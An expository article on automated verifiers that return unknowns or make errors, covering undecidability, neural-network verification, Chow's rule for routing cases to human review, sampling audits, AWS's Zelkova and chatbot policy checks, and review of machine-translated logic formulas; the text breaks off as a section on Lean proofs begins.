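# Verifiers that abstain or err, and how they shift uncertain cases to human review

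## What an automated verifier can answer, and where its unsettled cases go

An automated verifier is a program or model that checks a piece of work against a standard and returns a verdict. Programmers use verifiers to check code, mathematicians use them to check proofs, and companies use them to check security settings and chatbot answers. Breast-screening programmes have tried them on mammograms. A verifier can check thousands of items in the time a person needs for one, but it leaves some undecided and gets others wrong. A person usually has to deal with both, which reduces the time the verifier saves.

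How much work is left for human reviewers depends on how often the verifier fails to decide, whether its errors are wrong acceptances or wrong rejections, and what its operators do with the undecided cases.

### Verdicts, errors and specifications

A verifier can *accept* the work, *reject* it, or return *unknown*. It may return *unknown* because a logic solver ran out of time, the input is ambiguous, or the method is too coarse for the question. Withholding a verdict by design when confidence is too low is called *abstention*. Many verifiers, such as test suites, can only accept or reject, so their uncertain cases are mixed in with the other acceptances and rejections and can't be picked out.

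*Ground truth* is whether the work is actually correct, regardless of the verifier's verdict. A verifier makes a *false acceptance* (a false positive) when it accepts incorrect work, and a *false rejection* (a false negative) when it rejects correct work. These errors rarely do equal harm. A false rejection may cause an hour of needless rework, while a false acceptance in a security check may leave a database open to unauthorized users.

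*Coverage* is the share of cases on which the verifier gives a definite verdict, and the *selective error rate* is the share of those verdicts that are wrong. Either number means little without the other, because a verifier that answers only the easiest tenth of its cases can have a very low selective error rate and still save almost no work.

The *specification* is the exact statement of what the verifier checks, which may differ from what people wanted. A *sound* verifier never accepts work that violates its specification. A *complete* verifier correctly accepts or rejects every case, so it never returns "unknown". Without the word "correctly", a program that rejected everything would count as both sound and complete.

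People use "sound" and "complete" in different ways, which causes confusion. *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2025), a textbook on programs that analyse other programs, points out that people call a verification tool sound if it misses no error of the kind it looks for, even if it also raises false alarms. They call an automated testing tool sound if every error it reports is genuine, even if it misses others. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) uses "complete" for a guarantee that no candidate has been missed. Substituting 2 into x² = 4 confirms that 2 is a root, but it doesn't show whether there are other roots, such as −2.

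Soundness is relative to the specification, so it matters where the specification comes from. In ordinary program verification, a person writes it. Yin is concerned with systems in which a language model produces both the reasoning and the statement of what to check. In one of Yin's case studies, a checker got all 42 of its unit cases right but failed in use because the language model being examined had given it the wrong subproblems. The case studies are small, and Yin presents them as exercises of a framework. Still, the mechanism is believable without a large sample, because a correct verdict doesn't help if the checker was given the wrong question.

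### Why no verifier of programs settles everything

If a verifier were both sound and complete, people would only have to repair the work it rejected. A theorem in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) rules out such a verifier for computer programs in general. Rice proved it for sets of numbers that a program can list. If some of these sets have a property and others lack it, no general method can decide from an arbitrary listing program whether its set has the property.

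Rice's theorem, in the version programmers use, is about a program's behaviour, meaning which outputs it produces for which inputs, rather than the wording of its code. A property of behaviour is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and some don't. The theorem states that no procedure that always terminates can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour.

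Møller and Schwartzbach give a short proof for one such property. Suppose somebody had built an analyser that always terminates and always correctly answers the question "does the variable x keep the value k whenever this program runs?" Take any program M, and write a new program that does the following:

1. Set x to 17.
2. Run M.
3. If M finishes, set x to 18.

In the new program, x stays at 17 exactly when M never halts. The analyser, which reads the new program without running it, could therefore be used to determine whether M halts. Alan Turing had already proved that no program can do this for every M, so the analyser cannot exist. The same construction shows that other non-trivial properties are undecidable. Suppose a never-halting program lacks the property and some program B has it. A program that first runs M and then behaves like B has the property exactly when M halts. If a never-halting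 program has the property, the same argument applies to the opposite property.

Møller and Schwartzbach show that even if a verifier only has to handle programs that always halt, it cannot decide for all of them whether they can reach a failure state, so infinite loops are not the only obstacle. Suppose a procedure P could decide this. For any program T, let S be a program that takes an input of n characters, simulates T on T's own code for at most n steps, and fails if T accepts within that limit. S always halts, and it can fail if and only if T accepts its own code. Now let M be the program that takes the code of any T, builds S, runs P on S, accepts if P finds that S cannot fail, and rejects otherwise. Suppose M is given its own code. If M accepts, the S built from M can fail, so P must have found a failure and M should have rejected. If M rejects, that S cannot fail, so M should have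 accepted. Both cases are contradictory, so P cannot exist.

*Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, defines a verifier as a procedure that always terminates and answers "true" or "don't know" to a claim about a program. A verifier is sound if every "true" is right, and complete, in the paper's sense, if it answers "true" to every true claim. A sound and complete verifier would answer "don't know" exactly when the claim was false, so "don't know" would mean "no" and the verifier would be the decision procedure that Rice showed to be impossible.

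The theorem applies when claims depend only on a program's input-output behaviour, the verifier can prove at least one claim about each program, and whenever it proves a claim it also proves every weaker one. Such a verifier can be both sound and complete only in the trivial case where each available claim is true of all programs or of none.

So the builder of a program verifier has to give up guaranteed termination, soundness, or a definite answer in every case. Giving up termination gains little in practice, because an operator will stop a run that takes too long, and the result is then unknown. Some builders give up soundness. Møller and Schwartzbach note that modern analysers for real programming languages often do this to gain precision and speed. The remaining option is to stay sound and accept some unknowns. A verifier can be sound by answering "don't know" to everything, so the challenge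 is to answer "yes" as often as possible without using too much time or computation.

Rice's theorem concerns general methods that must work on every program, and Rice remarked that special methods will exist for particular cases. The theorem doesn't apply to an essay or an X-ray image, which has no formal specification, and there the unknowns come from ambiguity or weak evidence. Even where a complete method exists in principle, it may take too long to be useful, which also leaves some cases unknown.

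### A small incomplete verifier

Neural networks offer a case small enough to work by hand. A common building block is the ReLU, a function that returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1, and compute

h₁ = ReLU(x + 1), h₂ = ReLU(x), y = h₁ − h₂.

Since x is never negative, both ReLUs return their inputs unchanged, so y = (x + 1) − x = 1 for every x. The specification that y is at least 0.5 is therefore true.

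If the verifier uses *interval arithmetic*, it tracks only the lowest and highest value each quantity could take. From x in [0, 1], it gets h₁ in [1, 2] and h₂ in [0, 1]. To bound the difference, it pairs the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, and the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂, which gives y in [1 − 1, 2 − 0] = [0, 2]. The verifier cannot accept, because the lower end is below 0.5. It cannot reject either, because the range can include bad values that the network never produces, so it returns "unknown".

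The range is too wide because h₁ = 1 requires x = 0 while h₂ = 1 requires x = 1, and x cannot be both. Interval methods do not track such dependencies between hidden quantities, and *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives this as the reason their bounds are very loose.

Splitting the input interval in half fixes this. For x in [0, 0.5], h₁ lies in [1, 1.5] and h₂ in [0, 0.5], so y lies in [0.5, 1.5]. For x in [0.5, 1], h₁ lies in [1.5, 2] and h₂ in [0.5, 1], so y again lies in [0.5, 1.5]. The two halves cover every input, so y is always at least 0.5, and the verifier accepts after two additional passes. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) explains that splitting works in general because the overestimate shrinks as the input interval narrows.

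More computation can settle some unknowns, but others require a different method. With pieces of width w, the verifier finds y in [1 − w, 1 + w]. It needs 100 pieces to prove that y is at least 0.99. No finite number of pieces is enough to prove that y is at least 1, which is also true, because the lower bound is always below 1. The number of pieces also grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so five inputs cut into 100 pieces each make ten billion boxes.

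A better method would keep the formulas. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) describes a verifier, ReluVal, that does this where it can. In the example, it would carry x + 1 and x forward as expressions, subtract them, and get exactly 1 without any splitting. The paper's own illustration is a toy steering network whose output must not exceed 20. Plain intervals give a range of [0, 22], so the check is inconclusive. One round of splitting gives [2, 20], and symbolic intervals give [6, 16]. When an expression might be negative, ReluVal can't carry it through a ReLU as a single formula, so it switches to plain numbers there and uses splitting to recover the lost precision.

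Verifiers can differ greatly in how long they take to settle the same property. Wang and colleagues report that Reluplex, an earlier tool, ran for more than five days on a safety property of an aircraft collision-avoidance network and timed out, while ReluVal proved the property within four hours on one eight-core machine. An unknown result reflects what a method could do in the time it had, and is weak evidence about the work being checked.

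A verifier needs a different method to reject a specification. Suppose the specification were that y is at least 1.5, which is false. The interval [0, 2] doesn't settle this either, but a single trial does, because the input x = 0 gives y = 1. Anyone can easily check such a counterexample. The organisers of a yearly contest for verifiers rely on this, since they generally don't know the right answers in advance. When two tools disagree, the burden of proof falls on the tool that claims a violation, which must produce an input that shows one (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

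Even this check leaves some cases ambiguous, because specifications describe exact numbers while networks run on rounded ones. In earlier years the organisers allowed small discrepancies, so a proof of the original property and a counterexample to a slightly relaxed version of it could in principle both count as correct, even though they contradict each other. For 2026 they required the submitted input to meet the specification exactly. If the network's output then meets the conditions only to within 0.0001, the tool that submitted the input gets full points, but the organisers do not penalise tools that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, and concede that validity in borderline cases always depends on the software running the network.

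### Five ways to treat an unknown

When a verifier leaves a case undecided, the pipeline around it must accept the item anyway, reject it, discard it, use more computation on it, or send it to a person. *Escalation* means sending a case to a more expensive check, either a stronger model or a person.

A hypothetical batch of 10,000 items, 9,000 correct and 1,000 wrong, shows the consequences of each choice. The verifier sorts the items as follows.

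| | Accepted | Rejected | Unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct items | 8,100 | 450 | 450 | 9,000 |
| Wrong items | 40 | 760 | 200 | 1,000 |
| All items | 8,140 | 1,210 | 650 | 10,000 |

The verifier decided 9,350 cases, a coverage of 93.5%, and got 490 of them wrong, a selective error rate of 5.2%. Most of the errors were wrong rejections. Only 0.5% of the items it accepted are wrong, while 37% of the items it rejected are correct. Its acceptances are therefore fairly safe to trust, but discarding everything it rejects would throw away a good deal of sound work.

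Accepting the unknowns requires no human review up front. It adds 450 correct items and 200 wrong ones to the output, so 240 of the 8,790 accepted items are wrong, and the error rate among them rises from 0.5% to 2.7%.

Rejecting the unknowns keeps the error at 0.5% but doubles the correct work lost, from 450 items to 900, a tenth of all the correct work in the batch. Rejecting them is the natural default where a mistake is dangerous. *InfoAgent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder form of this in a system that generates infographics and checks them against a list of requirements. Each check returns pass, fail or unknown, and for checks that rely on a model's score, any score between two calibrated thresholds counts as unknown. The system certifies a graphic only if every critical check passes, so it withholds the certificate if even one critical check returns unknown.

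Discarding undecided items gives the same counts as rejecting them in this batch, but the two differ when the verdict has a further use. A teacher who rejects an unreadable exam gives it a zero, while a teacher who discards it gives no mark. Discarding avoids marking the 450 undecided correct items as wrong. It also distorts what remains, since the verifier failed to decide 5% of the correct items and 20% of the wrong ones, so the undecided cases are not a random sample. Of the remaining items, 91.4% are correct, against 90% in the full batch, and a manager who looked only at them would think the work slightly better than it is.

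How much extra computation helps depends on why the verifier got stuck. Suppose a longer run settles 60% of the unknowns without error, accepting 270 correct items and rejecting 120 wrong ones. That leaves 260 for a person to review. These are likely to be harder, so the time per case may rise as the number of cases falls. InfoAgent uses its extra computation for repair. It treats critical unknowns like failures, tries to fix the relevant part of the graphic, checks again, and records whatever it could not resolve. On 200 test requests, repair raised the share of graphics that met their whole checklist from 23.5% to 28.5%, so more than two thirds still fell short.

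Finally, a person can review the 650 unknowns, which takes 108 hours at ten minutes a case. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, this recovers the 450 correct items and stops the 200 wrong ones. It does not recover the other 450 correct items, which the verifier rejected outright. To recover those, the reviewer must also go through the rejections, which brings the total to 1,860 cases and 310 hours.

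| Treatment | Items accepted | Wrong items among them | Correct items lost | Review hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the unknowns | 8,790 | 240 (2.7%) | 450 | 0 |
| Reject or discard them | 8,140 | 40 (0.5%) | 900 | 0 |
| Compute longer, then review the remaining 260 | 8,590 | 40 (0.5%) | 450 | 43 |
| Review all unknowns | 8,590 | 40 (0.5%) | 450 | 108 |
| Review unknowns and rejections | 9,040 | 40 (0.4%) | 0 | 310 |

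Reviewing the unknowns instead of rejecting them all saves one correct item for every 14 minutes of work. Reviewing the rejections saves one for every 27 minutes. Whether either review is worth the time depends on how serious an error is, which the table doesn't show.

### When a review is worth its cost

C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, gave the standard answer in 1957 and developed it further in 1970. A character reader can name a letter or decline to name one, an option that engineers call the *reject option*. (The word is unfortunate here. In Chow's sense, to reject is to abstain, and the case goes to a person.)

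The rule is short. Let p be the chance that the automatic decision is wrong, L the cost of an error and c the cost of a review. Letting the decision stand costs pL on average. With a reviewer who never errs, a review costs c and nothing more. The review is therefore the cheaper option whenever pL > c, which is the same as

p > c / L.

If a review costs 10 and an error costs 500, the threshold for review is 10/500, or 2%. An item with a 3% chance of being wrong goes to the reviewer, because skipping review would cost 15 on average and checking it costs 10. For an item with a 1% chance, skipping review would cost 5 on average, so the reviewer doesn't check it.

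In the batch above, nothing distinguishes one unknown from another, so the rule can only use averages. Of the 650 unknowns, 31% are wrong, far above the threshold. Accepting them all would cost 200 × 500 = 100,000, while reviewing them costs 6,500. Of the 8,140 accepted items, 0.5% are wrong, far below the threshold. Leaving them unreviewed costs 40 × 500 = 20,000, while reviewing them all would cost 81,400. So the reviewer should check the unknowns and leave the accepted items alone, at least as long as the items within each group can't be told apart.

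Whether to review the rejected items depends on what a false rejection costs. At 500 each, the 450 false rejections cost 225,000, while a full review costs 12,100, so the review is worth doing. But if a program can generate a replacement for 20, the false rejections cost 9,000, and it's better to skip the review. The two kinds of error need separate thresholds, and someone who gives a pipeline a single error cost has probably considered only one of them.

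The same calculation applies to scoring in the neural-network competition. A correct verdict earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and an unknown or a timeout scores 0. An unknown therefore scores 10 points less than a correct answer, and an error scores 160 less. To maximise its expected score, a tool should answer only if its chance of being wrong is below 10/160, about 6%. Ladner and colleagues note that the organisers raised the penalty relative to 2022. A heavier penalty lowers that threshold, which favours returning "unknown" in more cases.

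Chow's rule rests on assumptions that often fail in working pipelines. It assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. If they get a share r of cases wrong, a review costs c + rL, and the threshold rises to c/L + r. In the example, a 1% reviewer error rate raises the threshold from 2% to 3%, and a 5% error rate raises it to 7%. The rule also assumes that there are always enough reviewers. If only 50 hours are available, there is time for 300 cases, and it makes sense to review the 300 with the highest chance of error and leave the rest unreviewed, even if many of those are above the threshold.

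The hardest assumption to meet is that p is known. A solver that times out gives no probability. A language model may give one, but it is useful only if it is calibrated, so that about 3% of the items marked "3%" are wrong. Where the probabilities are good, the rule can be applied to each item. It would probably send some of the 8,140 accepted items to review, since a group that averages 0.5% can easily include a few items at 5%. But items that the verifier is confidently wrong about get a low p and stay accepted.

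### The errors that never enter the queue

In the table above, the number of wrong items among those accepted falls to 40 and stays there. Neither reviewing the unknowns nor spending another 200 hours on the rejections changes it, because the 40 are false acceptances and the review queue contains only unknowns and rejections. A verifier with more false acceptances may well produce a shorter queue, so a falling workload can look like progress when more wrong items are being accepted.

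Some of these errors surface later, when the code crashes or the patient falls ill. The only way to find them sooner is an *audit*, a human check of cases the verifier has already decided. Checking all 8,140 acceptances would take about 1,357 hours, or 34 hours for each error found. Checking a random sample would take less time and miss most of the errors, but it can give an upper bound on how many there are.

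If a share q of the accepted items is wrong, the chance that n random audits find no error is (1 − q)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when q is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So if n audits find no errors, one can state with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. The limit is 1% after 300 clean audits and 0.1% after 3,000.

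At ten minutes each, 300 audits take 50 hours and 3,000 take 500 hours, which is more than the 310 hours needed to review every unknown and rejection in the batch. Each further tenfold increase in assurance takes ten times as many hours, which is why it takes so long to show that a verifier is very good.

A clean audit is also weaker evidence than it sounds. In the batch, 0.5% of the accepted items are wrong, so auditing 300 of them finds one or two errors on average, but finds none a little more than one time in five. The auditors would then correctly report that the error rate is probably below 1%, even though 40 accepted items are wrong. If they find one error, the rule of three no longer applies, and the 95% limit rises to about 1.6%.

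Auditors have to sample at random from the accepted items. If they pick the cases that look suspicious, they may find more errors per hour, but clean results put no limit on the error rate among the rest. Auditors also have to judge correctly. An auditor who checks against the same faulty specification as the verifier will agree with it even where the specification is wrong, so 3,000 such agreements limit only the rate at which the verifier departs from the specification. The limit also applies only to the stream the sample came from. If a new model starts producing the work, or somebody updates the verifier, auditors have to restart the count of clean audits from zero.

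## Amazon's logic-based checks of access policies and chatbot answers

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, runs two verifiers built on the same kind of logic solver. One, Zelkova, checks whether outsiders can reach a customer's data. The other, called Automated Reasoning checks, tests whether a chatbot's answer follows from a company's written rules. Zelkova works on policies already written in a formal language, so its unknown results come from the solver. The chatbot checks work on ordinary English, which a language model must first translate into logic, and the translation adds more unknown results.

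### What an SMT solver can answer

An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once. SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories", the theories being rules for particular kinds of data, such as numbers, strings of text or dates. Given "x is a whole number, x > 3 and x < 5", the solver returns *satisfiable* and the solution x = 4. Given "x > 3 and x < 2", it returns *unsatisfiable*, meaning no value works. The third possible result is *unknown*.

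To prove a claim, an engineer uses the solver to search for an exception to it. If the constraints that describe an exception are unsatisfiable, the claim holds. If they are satisfiable, the solver's solution is a counterexample. If the solver returns "unknown", the claim may or may not hold.

Many "unknown" results are timeouts. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues note in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* that the wildcards in Amazon's access policies make Zelkova's problem PSPACE-complete. No known method is fast on every problem of that kind, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Some theories are harder still. No procedure, however long it runs, can settle every case for equations in which whole-number variables multiply one another.

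Because a solver searches by rules of thumb, it may also solve one version of a problem in milliseconds and time out on a logically equivalent version with slightly different wording. *CloudSec* (2023), which describes a policy checker similar to Zelkova, calls these sudden slowdowns "performance cliffs". Zelkova runs several solvers on the same question, which helps because one may finish where another gets stuck. However, *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) points out that some checks are difficult to write in a form that all of Zelkova's solvers support.

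### How Zelkova checks an access policy

An access policy is a list of statements that allow or deny requests. A request succeeds only if some statement allows it and none denies it. Backes and colleagues, who described Zelkova in 2018, use a course folder as an example. The policy lets anyone read any file in the folder cs240, but denies students the file Answer.pdf. Zelkova represents a request by three variables: p for the person or group asking, a for the action and r for the file. The two statements become

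Allow: a = getObject, and r begins with "cs240/"

Deny: a = getObject, and p = students, and r = "cs240/Answer.pdf"

The policy grants a request exactly when Allow is true and Deny is false. Allow places no constraint on p because the statement applies to everyone.

Suppose the instructor wanted students to read only the exam, and teaching assistants to read only the exam and its answers. The instructor can write that as a stricter policy and use Zelkova to look for a request that the original policy grants and the stricter one doesn't. There are many, such as a stranger's request to read ClassRoster.pdf. The original policy protects the answers from students but leaves the rest of the folder open to anyone on the internet.

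Zelkova checks whether a policy is "public" by comparing it with a definition that AWS supplies. D'Antoni and colleagues explain that the definition identifies the small set of accounts, networks and users that the policy trusts, and counts any access beyond that set as public. Allowing access from too many IP addresses also makes a policy public. AWS wanted the check to work without further information from the customer, so the check can't account for whether the customer meant to publish the files.

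Backes and colleagues report that Zelkova answers 99% of policy questions in under 160 milliseconds. That figure doesn't show how many of the remaining checks ever finish. Zelkova is used many millions of times a day, so the other 1% is at least tens of thousands of questions daily.

Amazon S3, a file-storage service, uses Zelkova to warn customers about exposed storage areas, called buckets. According to All Things Distributed's *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning* (2019), "public" means that some public requests can get into the bucket, while "not public" means that none can. A solver that times out has proved neither. S3 would have to withhold the "not public" label after a timeout to keep it truthful, which leaves only "public". This is an inference from what the labels mean, and the message customers see may differ.

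Treating an unknown as unsafe suits this use because an administrator can check an unnecessary warning in a few minutes, while nobody has a reason to check a policy wrongly marked "not public". If a review costs $50 and a leak costs $500,000, the threshold from Chow's rule is 0.01%, so skipping the review would make sense only if fewer than one in 10,000 timed-out policies were really public. The administrator can also often fix the policy without understanding why the solver timed out, since adding a Deny statement can only remove access. On its Security Blog, AWS shows a public bucket disappearing from the warning list of IAM Access Analyzer for S3, which uses Zelkova, after the owner adds an explicit Deny.

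A finished proof can still mislead if it covers too little of the system. In *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user role called Ace, in account 111, that requests a photo from a bucket belonging to account 222. The bucket's policy allows account 111 but doesn't mention Ace, so Zelkova reports that Ace has no access when it checks that policy alone. But account 111 has its own policy that lets Ace read the bucket. AWS treats this as delegation, and the request succeeds. Barnett and colleagues built a tool that models such combinations and calls Zelkova for each single policy. When they tested their model against the real authorization engine, they found corner cases that led AWS to correct its documentation.

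### How the chatbot checks reach a result

For the chatbot checks, a company uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and language models turn it into logical rules. When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into *premises* (the facts of the case) and *claims* (what the answer asserts). An SMT solver then compares these with the rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes the solver's step as mathematically sound but warns that the translation may contain errors.

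The checks can return seven results. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives the logical condition for each, and the AWS documentation gives advice about them.

| Result | What it establishes | What AWS advises |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The claims follow from the rules and premises | Send the answer, log the proof, and look for text that the models did not translate |
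| Invalid | The claims contradict the rules and premises | Withhold the answer, then rewrite or block it |
| Satisfiable | The claims could be true or false, depending on facts not given | Add the missing conditions, ask the user, or send the answer with a caveat |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules, or the rules contradict one another | Look for a contradiction in the input, then in the rules |
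| Translation ambiguous | Nothing about the answer, because the translations disagree | Compare the readings, improve the descriptions of the variables, or ask the user |
| Too complex | Nothing, because the input exceeds processing limits | Shorten the input or simplify the rules |
| No translations | Nothing about the parts that the models could not translate | Add variables for relevant content, or filter out off-topic text |

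AWS gives the example of a rule that an employee who works full-time and has been there for more than 12 months is eligible for parental leave. An employee writes, "I've been here for 18 months. Can I take parental leave?" and the chatbot says yes. The premise is that the employee has been there for 18 months, and the claim is that they are eligible. The solver looks for a case that fits the rule and the premise but in which the employee is not eligible, and finds one in which the employee works part-time. It also finds a case in which the employee works full-time and is eligible, so the result is "satisfiable". The developer's program can then compare the two cases, identify working hours as the difference, and ask the employee whether they work full-time. If they do, the part-time case is ruled out and the answer is valid.

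The solver finished its work here. All that was missing was a fact, and the employee knows it.

If the employee mentions working part-time and the chatbot still says yes, the result is again "satisfiable", because the rule covers only full-time staff and leaves everyone else's eligibility open. The handbook's author would probably expect "invalid". To get that result, the rule would have to make an employee eligible *if and only if* both conditions hold. The sentence "full-time employees with more than 12 months' service are eligible" can be read either way, and the solver can't determine which reading the company meant.

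To catch unreliable translations, several language models translate each exchange independently, and the confidence score is the share of models whose translations agree in meaning. An and colleagues used three models and report unanimity as the default threshold. Below the threshold, the checks abstain because, according to AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckFinding*, an ambiguity makes it "unsound to continue". If one exchange produces several results, the worst becomes the overall result, and AWS ranks an ambiguous translation as worse than an invalid claim. Even unanimity doesn't prove a translation correct, because three models can share a misreading.

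A valid result covers only what the variables capture. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who wants to submit homework late with a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the checks may find the claim valid. The checks return results but don't block anything themselves, so if a developer's program ignores the results, it accepts every answer.

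### What the 99% figure measures

In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", which could be read to mean that the checks recognise 99 of every 100 correct answers. An and colleagues, who work at AWS, report a figure of the same size for a different measure, "soundness", which they define as one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. This definition is looser than the usual one, which allows no wrong approvals.

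Amazon's researchers tested the checks on 563 question-and-answer pairs about written policies, running each pair three times. They made most of the faulty answers by altering correct ones, for instance by removing a condition or swapping yes and no. Nobody had reviewed the machine translation of the policies into logical rules.

| | Approved as valid | Not approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 | 1,131 |
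| Other answers | 10 | 548 | 558 |

The checks approved a wrong answer in 10 of 1,689 cases, which gives a soundness of 99.4%. Undecided cases count toward the total but never as errors, so a checker that approved nothing would score 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that this measure rewards abstention, so they also report that the checks approved only 14.9% of the correct answers. Of the answers the checks approved, 5.6% were wrong. Ordinary accuracy, the share of answers correctly sorted into valid and not valid, was 42.4%.

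Soundness also depends on how often the chatbot's answers are faulty. The checks approved 1.8% of the faulty answers, and a third of the test answers were faulty, so 0.6% of all decisions were wrong approvals. If only 5% of the answers were faulty, the same checks would have a soundness of 99.9%.

Much of the caution comes from requiring three translations to match. With a single translation, the checks approved 317 correct answers and 27 faulty ones. Requiring all three to match removed 17 of the faulty approvals but also 148 of the correct ones, about nine correct approvals lost for each faulty one removed. This is worthwhile if a wrong approval does more than nine times the harm of an unnecessary deferral, as it may when a chatbot misquotes the terms of a loan.

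In this test, sending every unapproved answer to a person would have meant reviewing 89% of all answers. An and colleagues propose that a language model first revise the answer using the checks' feedback, with a customer-support agent taking over if necessary. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of valid answers from 9% to 46%, as judged by the same checks. Within five rounds, revision succeeded for 83% of the invalid answers and 69% of the satisfiable ones, but for only 25% of those with ambiguous translations. For these, An and colleagues found that revising the rules was more effective.

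In a case study of an airline's refund policy, people spent several hours correcting the machine-translated rules. One clause offered a possible refund after a delay of at least five hours but did not make clear whether passengers who flew anyway could claim it. After the corrections, the checks approved 20 of 44 correct answers, up from 11, and none of 18 faulty ones, down from two. About a third of the tests were not used for the revision. Finding no wrong approvals among only 18 faulty answers is still compatible with a true rate as high as 15%.

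### Sorting doubtful translations for human review

In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) studied where a reviewer should start when there are thousands of translations to check. They used two datasets that pair English text with logical formulas, which researchers use to train and test translation systems. Two reviewers trained in logic found wrong formulas in 42.5% of 275 FOLIO entries and 42% of 100 MALLS entries. One MALLS sentence described a vacation as relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities, but its formula reversed the implication, so that every relaxing vacation had to include both.

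Brunello and colleagues then tested whether a language model could have identified which formulas the reviewers should check. The model received the text, the formula and the meaning of each symbol, and answered "yes" (correct), "no" (incorrect) or "?" (uncertain or ambiguous). For "no" and "?" it also proposed a new formula. To measure the results, an SMT solver checked whether each formula was equivalent to the reviewers' corrected one, but the solver did not affect the order of the queue.

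The queue began with outputs that the program couldn't parse, since these contained no usable verdict. The "?" cases followed, then the "no" cases, then the "yes" cases. After the model's repairs, the formulas were correct in 28% of the "?" cases, 51% of the "no" cases and 93% of the "yes" cases, averaged over three models and three datasets.

Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, was the best of the three models. Using its verdicts and repairs, a reviewer would need to check the following shares of each dataset to make 90% of the formulas correct.

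| | Original formulas, random order | New machine translations, random order | Model's verdicts and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 76% | 61% | 20% |
| MALLS | 76% | 29% | 5% |

For FOLIO, the reviewer would check about 55 entries instead of about 210. Only part of the saving comes from the order of the queue. On MALLS, just replacing the original formulas with new machine translations cuts the share of entries to review from 76% to 29%. With the best prompt on FOLIO, the reviewer had to check 17% of the entries to reach 90% accuracy and 35% to reach 95%. With GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, the reviewer had to check 46% of FOLIO to reach 90%, even with that model's best prompt.

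These results come from a simulation in which the reviewer never errs. For 9.1% of FOLIO entries and 7% of MALLS entries, the two real reviewers initially disagreed about whether the original formula was correct.

The "yes" group held about half of each dataset, and with Gemma more than 97% of the formulas in it were correct. In FOLIO that leaves up to four wrong formulas among roughly 138, and a reviewer who stops at 90% never sees these false acceptances. Brunello and colleagues don't break them down by type, but most are probably errors of meaning, such as a reversed implication, because a simple parser can catch a missing bracket. The 93% average for "yes" is also inflated by the third dataset, a control with no wrong formulas. Without it the average falls to about 90%, so for a typical model and prompt, about one in ten of the formulas at the back of the queue is wrong.

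### Unfinished proofs and untrusted translations

In the control dataset, ambiguity produced more unknowns than solver timeouts did. Brunello and colleagues gave the solver 30 seconds per question, and it timed out on 0.4% of the 213 entries, or about one. The reviewers judged 18 of the same entries ambiguous. In MALLS, the solver never timed out, and the reviewers judged 51% of the entries ambiguous.

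More time, another solver or a simpler version of the problem may resolve a timeout, and the resulting answer is as reliable as any other the solver gives. More computation doesn't make an ambiguous sentence clearer, because translating it again only produces more formulas. A solver can determine which formulas are stricter, but not which one the writer meant.

*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) uses that ordering to find out what to ask the writer. For example, a language model might translate "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated" as requiring certificates from both sides, certificates plus a signed token, certificates plus an approved network address, or any valid credential. The solver arranges these by strictness. A language model then judges, one step at a time, the loosest requirement that still guarantees what the sentence demands and the strictest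 requirement that the sentence itself guarantees. Situations between these two limits are still in doubt. For instance, someone may have to decide whether a request with certificates but no token counts as authenticated. If the service handles card payments, the industry's security standard requires proof of authorization specific to payments, so certificates alone would not be enough.

Experts judged 20 of the method's translations of AWS security requirements and found none unsafe to enforce. Choosing the most common translation instead was unsafe in five of the 20 cases. With so few cases, the method's error rate could still be as high as 14%. Among another 152 statements, Acar and Goldweber confirmed three unsafe choices, but they inspected only the cases a language model had flagged, so there may be more.

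Another approach is to translate the formula back into English, translate that English into logic again, and compare the two formulas. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett treat agreement as evidence that the translation is faithful, and use disagreement to locate the faulty step. This catches meaning lost during the round trip, but it can miss a misreading in the first translation. If that translation of the parental-leave rule wrongly says "if and only if", an accurate round trip will reproduce the error and the two formulas will agree.

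Test questions can miss the same mistake. A full-time employee with 18 months' service is eligible under both readings of the rule, so a test with that employee returns "valid" whichever reading the company meant. *LEANGUARD* (2026) cites work by Singh and colleagues on a verifier trained to detect wrong translations that leave the solver's verdict unchanged. Somebody has to supply correct translations to train or test such a verifier, which for the leave rule means asking the company whether part-time staff are eligible.

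## Machine-checked mathematical proofs, and the statements no machine checks

A mathematician who wants a computer to check a proof faces the same translation problem as the company with the leave rule, but has a much stricter checker. Lean is a programming language in which people write theorems and proofs so that a computer can check every step. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem as written in Lean is almost certainly true. But it may not be the theorem the mathematician had in mind, and Lean can't check whether the two match.

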